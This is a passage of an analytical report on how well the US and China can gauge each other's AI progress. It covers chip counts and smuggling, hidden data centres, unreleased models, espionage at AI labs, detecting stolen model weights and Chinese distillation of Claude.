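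Investors could therefore learn very little from the $5.576 million figure about what it would cost to build a company like DeepSeek. But the $1.6 billion figure isn't evidence that DeepSeek misreported the cost of the run. It depends on an estimate of how many chips the company had, so it can't be used to check that estimate.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek had H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. Allen notes that admitting to using them would mean confessing to activity illegal under American law, so the company would have a reason to say it used only H800s. But Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales in China in the year when it could legally sell H800s there, so DeepSeek could have bought a large stock lawfully. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023.

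### How many chips does Huawei make?

Official and independent estimates of Huawei's output have differed by a factor of four. The lowest, at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, in testimony to a House subcommittee that June (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used the same number, which TrendForce contrasted with a much higher one from the Wall Street Journal. TechNode (2025) reported a forecast by the bank Mizuho, and The Decoder covered SemiAnalysis's estimates. For 2026, KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* (2025) describes early plans, Epoch AI gives an estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a press figure.

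| Published | Estimate from | Year covered | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Wall Street Journal, in TrendForce | 2025 | Over 800,000 |
| May 2025 | Mizuho, in TechNode | 2025 | 700,000 |
| June 2025 | Kessler, in Zafar | 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder | 2024 and 2025 | 507,000 and 805,000 |
| September 2025 | Unnamed sources, in KrASIA | 2026 | 600,000 of the 910C; up to 1.6 million dies in all |
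| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 2025 and 2026 | 800,000 and 1.5 million |
| 2026 | Tom's Hardware | 2026 | 1.6 million |

The gap may exist because Kessler was talking only about what Chinese factories could produce. Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) made by TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis. Its 910C chip uses two dies, so the stockpile was enough for over 1.4 million chips. Adding chips from this stock to a domestic output of 200,000 could give something like the independent figures. Alternatively, Kessler's estimate may have been too low. He was defending his department's controls, and a low figure made them look effective.

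The Council on Foreign Relations was also sceptical of the higher figures. It treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption and double the highest public estimate, although the Journal and Mizuho had already published figures around that level. Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that Huawei made about that many.

Some of the apparent disagreement may arise because some sources count dies and others count chips. KrASIA gives a figure of 1.6 million dies for 2026, which would make at most 800,000 chips of the 910C type at two dies each, but Tom's Hardware reports 1.6 million chips. Confusing the two would put an estimate off by a factor of two.

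Epoch AI bases its estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip production on the supply of memory, which it considers the main limit. It estimates that stockpiled and smuggled Samsung memory is enough for 430,000 910C chips, and that Chinese and smuggled memory would be enough for 320,000 of the newer 950DT. Another 750,000 chips would use a slower memory that is easier to get. The total is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. The Wall Street Journal reported the same total, but the two estimates may not be fully independent because the 750,000 figure came from a press report of Huawei's plans.

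Estimators also have to correct their own figures. An earlier Epoch AI analysis cited a report that Huawei had made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, well under SemiAnalysis's later figure for all Ascends that year. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, in April 2026 it found that it had counted some of the cloud company Oracle's chips twice. This had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, an error larger than a year of Huawei's output.

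### What the count misses

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its count of smuggled chips on indictments and investigative reporting, which account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2025. Many shipments presumably went unnoticed, so its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The gap between the two ends of that range is larger than Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

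Customs data can sometimes reveal signs of smuggling. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove that the servers contained banned ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Kessler contradicted him, according to Quartz. In June 2025 CNAS, a Washington think tank, collected press reports that together suggested tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024.

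Rented chips are even harder to count. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia, and an analyst with a photograph of the data centre would count the site as Malaysian. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes a deal for Tencent to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle. It also reports that the White House said Moonshot had used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips at a site in Thailand. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the total that Chinese companies rent remains unknown. The cloud companies may know it, but if so they had not shared it with the public or, as far as the writer knew, with the US government.

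Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, shows how slowly the authorities can find out what is happening. American investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean officials the following month. Nvidia then stopped selling to it, and the Justice Department took over the criminal case. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until November 2026. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, argued that Commerce had left out a designation needed to make the listing effective. Tom's Hardware disagreed in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential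 loophole for lower-performance chips*, because other rules already cover the most advanced chips.

On 16 November 2026, the United States tightened its rules to require overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The new rule also requires licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report on their use. Data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, face a separate licence requirement. If companies comply, Washington will have a record of rented compute that it did not have before. But a customer could still hide behind an intermediary, and the record would not cover what Chinese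 companies rented before the rule.

Spreading chips over many sites makes them harder to find. Quartz reported in 2025 on plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. That averages about 3,200 chips per site, few enough for each site to look fairly ordinary. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 78 per cent) and warns that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

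Analysts may find a data centre without knowing who uses it or for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. In September 2026 DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a site in the same region, according to TechNode (2026), which would be half of all the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. People familiar with the plan said the chips would run models for users, though an outsider would probably take a site that size for a training centre. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses American compute unless cloud companies check their customers, and expresses hope that officials secretly keep a credible estimate.

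### Could a large data centre stay hidden?

Researchers who study how to verify possible AI treaties have asked whether secret data centres could be found, because a country that signed a limit on training might build one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer, whose software picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. None of the sites was assumed to be concealed, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis. They do not estimate the overall probability of finding a secret site, and this test is the closest they come.

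The limit falls at about that size because smaller sites have less conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records also become less useful for smaller sites, because there may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres in the world above 0.1 megawatts, compared with perhaps 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts.

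DeepSeek's V3 run would have been below this limit. At 1.3 kilowatts each, its 2,048 H800s would draw less than 3 megawatts, about as much as one of the sites Clymer's software missed. The chips were part of a larger fleet, so they may have been in a bigger and more visible building, but DeepSeek didn't need a conspicuous site to train the model.

A state that deliberately hid its site could conceal something larger. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but that nobody could rule it out. They estimate that about a million chips worldwide have no known owner, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts. Some aircraft-carrier reactors produce that much electricity, so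 a state might be able to power such a site off the grid. Chips are also becoming about 1.6 times more efficient each year. If this continues, the same compute would need only 10 megawatts after five or six years.

A state might also try to hide a data centre under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model, and researchers have not seriously investigated how easily other countries could detect it.

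Several other methods could help to find a hidden site. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest infrared images, which might show the site's heat, along with energy monitoring and customs data on key components. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also propose questioning suppliers of specialised equipment and inspecting suspicious sites, but inspections need the other country's consent. They note that inspections become less effective as developers get better at training a model across many small clusters, whereas whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still help. Spies and intercepted messages might add a lot, but Koopmanschap and Barten think it is hard to tell from public information what agencies could achieve by combining all these methods.

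An agency could be fairly sure of finding a site like the zone in AI 2027, but much less sure that a rival had no undeclared site with 20,000 chips.

### What a good count leaves unknown

Even if an agency knew how many chips a Chinese developer had, and where, it would still have to estimate how much useful work they do. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their theoretical speed in practice than Nvidia's do, largely because Huawei's software is less mature. Engineers can improve that software without any change that would show up in satellite images.

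Better training methods have a similar effect. If researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, their company gains about as much as if it had doubled its chips for that task, but no new building goes up and no customs record changes. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a problem for treaties, because a limit on compute has to fall as methods improve and would eventually cover sites too small to find. It is also a problem for an agency estimating a rival's progress. In late 2024, an exact count of DeepSeek's chips would have shown that it had far fewer than the largest American companies, but not how good a model its engineers could train on 2,048 of them.

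## What can either side learn about models that are never released?

Satellite images and customs records can show how much a developer could train, and tests can show how good its released models are. Neither can reveal a finished model that the developer keeps to itself. Companies hold models back for ordinary reasons: they may be testing for dangerous abilities, waiting for enough chips to serve customers, or using the model to speed up their own research. In the meantime, any comparison of released models is out of date, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

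### From public lag to internal lag

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally capable one in November and releases it in December. (The dates are invented.) An outsider sees the two releases and counts a public lag of eight months. But the companies built the models in January and November, so the internal lag is ten months. The extra two months arise because the American company held its model back for three months and the Chinese company for only one:

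internal lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

10 = 8 + 3 − 1

The rule works for any dates. A company's finishing date is its release date minus its holding time, and the internal lag is the Chinese finishing date minus the American one:

(Chinese release − Chinese holding time) − (American release − American holding time)

The public lag is the time between the two companies' releases. It differs from the actual lag by the difference between their holding times, so it is correct if both companies wait equally long before release.

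| Term | In the example | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Public lag | 8 months | Anyone who can test both models |
| American holding time | 3 months | The American company, and officials it tells |
| Chinese holding time | 1 month | The Chinese company, and officials it tells |

Each government can ask its own companies how long they waited to release a model, but not the other side's. In the example, Washington could add the American company's three-month wait to the eight-month gap between releases and conclude that its lead was at most eleven months, since any Chinese wait would shorten it. Beijing could subtract the Chinese company's one-month wait from the same gap and conclude that it was at least seven months behind, since any American wait would lengthen the gap. If Washington thought the Chinese company might have waited as long as six months, its estimate would run from five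 months to eleven, a range three times the two-month lead that the committee in AI 2027 was arguing about.

The rule has limits even for someone who knows all three terms. Developers keep improving a model after their staff start using it, so "finished" is a matter of judgement. The rule also describes only a level of ability that both sides have already released, so an analyst estimating how far apart the best in-house models are today has to assume that the lag and the holding times haven't changed much since. The rule doesn't apply to a model that is never released, because there is no release date to count from.

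### How long do Chinese companies wait?

The pace of Chinese releases is easy to follow. Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in the same month that Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The two months between Z.ai's models don't rule out a long wait before release, though they make one seem unlikely. A company that held every model for six months could still release one every two months if it always had three waiting.

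Money is a better reason to think the wait before release is short. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Chinese AI companies had far less funding than their American rivals, and that several of the Chinese companies were hurrying to list on the stock market. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chip manufacturing but had barely begun to support the companies that train models. Models also lose their value quickly. K3 ranked third on one index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times. If Moonshot had waited until the autumn to release K3, it would have lost most of the publicity and presumably much of the income.

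Some Chinese companies have stopped publishing the weights of their best models, though this is not the same as keeping the models secret. Alibaba began withholding weights in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, according to Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, a newsletter article. In the spring of 2026 it launched Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus only as online services, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, doubted that Alibaba's shift was typical of Chinese developers, since giving models away had won them users around the world and the government's approval. In August 2026 Alibaba partly changed course, releasing Qwen3.8-Max with a promise to publish its weights a week later, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, a report in the Chinese state press.

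An American agency can still test a closed model by buying access. But it can't study the model's design or run it in private, and the company can see the agency's questions, close its account or change the model halfway through the tests. These limits make the public lag somewhat harder to measure. Whether a model is closed or open doesn't reveal the holding time, because a company can sell a closed model the day it is ready or publish the weights of one it has had for half a year.

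The Chinese government has considered going further by restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Officials discussed this in July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Less than a month later, Alibaba promised to publish its best model's weights, so either the talks had not yet produced a rule or the rule allowed open-weight releases. A strict ban would reduce American knowledge more than any number of closed models, because it would remove the only term in the formula that Washington can measure for itself.

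### Might China have better models in private?

Alex Stamos called it only "quite possible" that China was keeping very good models private. A year earlier, Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, assumed that China's best was "behind the curtain" and said that Americans "should assume that at all times", according to The Washington Times (2025).

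Neither man pointed to a particular model. Kuiken's rule may be a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence, since he would apply it whatever China had built. His commission had also recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build general AI, and he thought it would cost $10 billion to $30 billion. A hidden Chinese model would strengthen the case for the programme.

Chinese companies would also have to train a secret model on the same limited supply of chips that they need for their public ones, so a secret general model far ahead of everything China has released seems unlikely. A smaller system that the military had adapted for hacking is more plausible, because it would need fewer chips and no customers, and its owners would have good reason to keep it secret. The British and American tests of K3's hacking ability would not have detected such a system.

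### Restrictions on Chinese researchers

An outsider could learn how long a Chinese company holds back its models from someone who works there, but Beijing has been making such people harder to meet. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned the trips. By May 2026 some staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Some of them had previously only had to report their travel plans. The government chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank, so the rule could cover a junior engineer who knew a lot.

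In September, Bloomberg reported that the rule now covered families too. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September, for cases ranging from criminal investigations to threats to China's technological security.

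Beijing had long applied similar travel rules to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state companies, so extending them to AI doesn't show that China has a secret model to protect. Officials were also angry about Manus, an AI company that began in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The travel rules may be meant as much to keep talented people in China as to protect secrets.

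The effect on American intelligence is much the same either way. A foreign trip is the safest time for a case officer to meet an engineer, and an engineer whose family can't leave China is much less likely to defect. Both The Straits Times and The Business Times note that the policy could push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Over time, this might give Western agencies more sources who know how Chinese laboratories work, but fewer who know about their latest work.

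### What American companies reveal

American companies usually publish a system card, a long report on safety and capability tests, when they release a model. The card can help a rival work out how long the company had been testing the model, but only after the release.

Delays in releasing a model are sometimes public. In June 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, given the administration's concerns about safety and national security. By July, outside testers were ranking Fable 5 against K3. Anyone in Beijing who followed the news therefore knew that the models existed and that officials in Washington considered them dangerous. The Straits Times reported that worry about Mythos was one reason Chinese officials wanted to protect their own models. If an American company quietly delays a model because it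 wants to use it first or has too few chips to sell it, Beijing gets no such warning.

The Chinese security services have said little in public about what they know. According to The Korea Times, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote in September 2026 that Claude and GPT could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software. He could have learned this from the companies' own announcements. His ministry probably knows more, but nothing in his article shows that it does.

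American defenders also use American models to predict future capabilities. A security researcher told Axios that he tests frontier models to track their progress in skills such as persuasion and finding software flaws, and that he worried restricting access would make it harder for defenders to anticipate Chinese systems. If Chinese models are some months behind, the best American model today roughly shows what they will be able to do. An agency can use it to prepare for a Chinese model it has never seen, but not to find out whether that model already exists.

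### Do foreign governments have people inside?

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, an American company, made the strongest public claim, concluding after many months of investigation that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. The Washington Times says the claim rests on interviews with laboratory staff and executives, intelligence officers, hackers, lawyers and special forces operators.

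People in these jobs may know a lot about poor security, but few of them would know whether a particular colleague was reporting to Beijing. Those who did know from secret sources couldn't easily say so in an interview for a public report. "Penetrated" is also vague, since it could mean one employee who passes on office gossip or an agent with access to everything.

A simple calculation shows that the claim is easy to believe and hard to use. If each of n employees has a chance p of working for a foreign government, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

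1 − (1 − p)^n

For 2,000 employees and a p of one in a thousand, this gives 86 per cent. If p is one in 200, Dean's guess for privileged staff in his supplement to AI 2027, it gives over 99.9 per cent. So "almost certainly" follows from fairly modest assumptions about a large company, but nobody has measured p.

The chance of an informant is lower for an unreleased model that few people know about. In AI 2027, about 200 employees know what Agent-2 can do. The chance that at least one of them is an informant is 63 per cent at Dean's rate and 18 per cent at one in a thousand. A company could therefore employ a spy and still keep its newest model secret from the agency the spy works for.

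### The recorder at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room where staff discussed technical research, product plans and partnerships. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, the Justice Department says someone installed it behind a television around 28 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, and that OpenAI found it two days later. The company identified an employee it thought responsible and went to the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineering lead, on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting conversations.

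The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) describes the device as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a camera sensor and a memory card. A Chinese company, Seeed Studio, makes it, but that is not evidence of who was using it.

Prosecutors first stressed the engineer's Saudi connections, saying that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. His wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors said a Saudi military official had bought, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyer replied that he had an interview for American citizenship in November. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that the case showed how far people would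 go to overtake the United States in AI or stay close to it, Frudd reported for The Epoch Times.

The case has since looked less like espionage. In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge then granted him bail, remarking that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors still say he had trade-secret material on his computer, and have suggested he may have wanted the recordings for his own business. The trial could change this, but for now the case is not evidence that any government had a source at OpenAI.

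The Alfozan case shows how much one employee might collect. Prosecutors say they found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that they claim the meeting recordings were made throughout September, and that he uploaded some to Dropbox and sorted AI-written transcripts by date. If that is right, most of the recordings predate the device in the conference room, and OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed anyone making them.

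OpenAI said it had seen no sign of improper access to its model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which summarises a Fortune report. This is reassuring about theft, but much less so about what an outsider could learn of the company's progress. A foreign analyst could work out how long OpenAI held a model before release from just two dates, when the company finished it and when it released it. The release date is public, and executives might well mention the completion date in a meeting.

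Governments have recruited staff at American technology companies before. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes an alleged scheme to pass private information about Twitter users to Saudi representatives. The department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a guilty verdict against one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, for acting as a foreign agent. The other left the country before prosecutors could charge him. Saudi officials wanted to identify their critics, but someone seeking a release date could recruit an insider at an AI laboratory in the same way.

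### Which side sees more?

Public evidence suggests that China knows more about unreleased American models than the United States knows about unreleased Chinese ones, although the United States has better access to released models. American testers can download and examine most of the leading Chinese models, while Chinese testers have to use American frontier models through accounts that the companies can close. But American companies hire from all over the world, and their disputes with the government about unreleased models often reach the press. Chinese companies hire mostly Chinese staff, whom the state can stop from leaving the country. The CIA's director said in 2025 that the agency was short of human sources on China. The overall comparison is inferred from how open each country is, and either country's intelligence services may have sources that outsiders don't know about.

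Beijing also has more to gain from a well-placed source. In the example, Washington's maximum of eleven months is only one month too high because the Chinese company released its model quickly. Beijing's minimum of seven months is three months too low because the American company waited longer. If Chinese companies do hold their models back for only a few weeks, an American spy who found out the exact dates would add little to what Washington already knows from CAISI's tests.

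Using release dates to estimate China's unreleased progress depends on Chinese companies continuing to release models quickly, which they seem to do largely because they need the money. A better-funded company, or a state project with no customers, could withhold a model for as long as it liked. Washington would then have no release date to count from, and might have little evidence beyond an estimate of the project's chips.

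## Would a government know that its model weights had been stolen?

A rival's best unreleased model might be stolen from someone else. To be sure, the owner's government would need someone to notice the theft, identify the thief, and learn whether the thief was running the model. As of November 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The evidence therefore comes from related cases, such as long intrusions into other networks, stolen documents, and the distillation of American models by Chinese companies.

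The American government would probably depend on the company to report the theft, because the weights sit on private servers. Companies don't always report breaches. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign state. They may have been right, but they did not consult the agencies best placed to check.

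### How a large file helps the defender

A weights file stores one number for each of a model's parameters, so its size is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, so its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3's weights are about 10 terabytes. A file this large has to leave through equipment that the company can monitor.

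The company can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. The shortest time in which the file could then leave over the network is

minimum time = file size / permitted rate

Transferring ten terabytes (80 trillion bits) would take about 22 hours at a permitted rate of 1 gigabit per second, and about 93 days at 10 megabits per second. A limit near the lower rate would produce the delay of more than three months that OpenBrain achieves after losing Agent-2.

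The delay gives the defenders more chances to notice the transfer. If they had a 1 per cent chance of spotting it on any given day, independently of other days, they would have a 61 per cent chance of spotting it within 93 days. A model the size of K3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take only 26 days at the same transfer rate, and the chance would fall to 23 per cent. Smaller models and better compression therefore make theft harder to detect, even if the company's monitoring does not change.

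The limit also has to be strict and apply specifically to the few machines that hold the weights, which is easier if the company keeps few copies. Monitoring total traffic would do little to reveal a theft, because a company with many customers may send out 10 terabytes in the ordinary course of business. At about four bytes of English text per token, that is equivalent to some 2.5 trillion tokens. Anthropic described controls of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for its most capable model. It hoped eventually to make the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed, even after breaking into its systems.

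### What RAND's security levels imply

In 2024 RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop. The supplement to AI 2027 uses these levels.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
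| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels grade how well a company prevents theft, but many of the same measures also help detect it. A company that restricts access to the weights, records who uses them and limits outgoing data is more likely to stop a thief, and also more likely to notice a successful theft. A company at SL2 would probably have few of these measures. One at SL3 has better records, but a state service that can defeat its access controls may also be able to avoid its monitoring.

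AI 2027 places its fictional leading American company at SL2 on RAND's security scale in late 2025. Real companies have published some of their own security goals, which are modest against states. Anthropic's stricter standard of May 2025 aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders working for them. This is roughly SL3. RAND thought that a company could not reach SL5, the highest level, without help from the national security agencies.

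Outside assessments since then have mostly come from people with general security experience, not from audits. Examples include Gladstone AI's claim about Chinese penetration and the testimony at the House Intelligence Committee hearing of 21 July 2026, described in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away after 2001.

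Cilluffo wanted to rethink counterintelligence (the work of catching foreign spies) because the government is no longer the only one holding secrets. In 2024, the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center told The Washington Times (2025) that it was starting a new effort with selected AI firms. The White House has also told the security agencies to help protect advanced models, but according to Defense One it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum research. No witness in Defense One's account mentioned a confirmed theft of weights. This is weak evidence that no theft had occurred, since the hearing was public and anyone who knew of a secret case could not have described it.

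### How long intruders have stayed hidden

State hackers have stayed in important networks for a year or more. By SolarWinds' own account, intruders first entered the American software company's network in September 2019. They began putting malicious code into its products in February 2020, and customers, including several federal departments, installed it that spring. FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the intrusion in December 2020, about 15 months after it started, while investigating a theft of its own tools. The American government learned from FireEye that Russian spies were in its networks. SolarWinds' chief executive later said the intruders might have arrived as early as January 2019.

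China's Salt Typhoon intrusion into American telecommunications networks became public in autumn 2024. That December, a White House official estimated that it had lasted one to two years. CISA (2025) and its foreign partners described an overlapping set of intrusions aimed at "persistent, long-term access to networks", and the British cyber agency dated that wider activity to at least 2021. According to Digi24, the CIA's Michael Ellis still called the breach an extremely serious threat in September 2026, almost two years after its discovery.

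Copying by an insider at an AI company has also gone unnoticed for months. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors alleged that he started copying files in May 2022. When Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, he said he was keeping evidence of his own work. The company found the earlier copying only in January 2024, after learning that he had appeared at a Beijing investor event as the head of a Chinese start-up. Macias' *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony* (2026) reports that a former CIA officer later told a Senate committee that Ding had used the technology to build a company.

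| Case | Start | Discovery | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | About 15 months |
| Google engineer | May 2022 | January 2024 | About 19 months |
| Salt Typhoon | 2022 or 2023, by an official's estimate | 2024 | One to two years |

These intervals are much longer than the month that Dean, in the AI 2027 supplement, gives the American government to discover the theft of Agent-2. They are not a fair sample, though. The SolarWinds intruders wanted to read messages over a long period and had no need to move terabytes at once, so someone taking a weights file might be easier to notice during the transfer. But a thief who gets the file out has no reason to stay in the network, so defenders would not have the months they needed to catch the others. The table also omits undiscovered intrusions, which probably makes detection look better than it is.

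Officials therefore have to decide how much comfort to take from silence. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has taken the weights, and that their defences would notice half of such thefts. The probability of a theft given no alarm is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11 per cent

Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model's weights have been stolen, and their defences have detected no theft. If those defences would detect nine thefts in ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If they would detect only one in ten, it falls to 18 per cent, and officials have learned almost nothing from the lack of an alert. These numbers are invented, but a government would need similar estimates to make this judgement, and nobody has published a measured detection rate for the theft of weights.

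Model weights have escaped by other routes. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in 2023 after Meta gave it to selected researchers, and in January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. Neither was the best model of its day, and both leaks were easy to notice because the leakers posted the files on the internet. An intelligence agency would keep stolen weights secret.

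### Distillation as a test of noticing

The Chinese distillation campaigns are the closest real test of whether American developers notice someone copying their models. The distillers collect only model outputs, through a service whose owner can log them, and never access the weights.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation by a company in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that three Chinese developers had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

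| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic said linked the campaign to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach alone. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. Groups of accounts sent near-identical prompts focused on the same few skills, and in DeepSeek's case they also shared payment methods and ran on coordinated schedules. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their services.

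Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic learned what a Chinese model was going to be good at before anyone outside MiniMax could test it, which is unusual knowledge for an American company to have about a rival.

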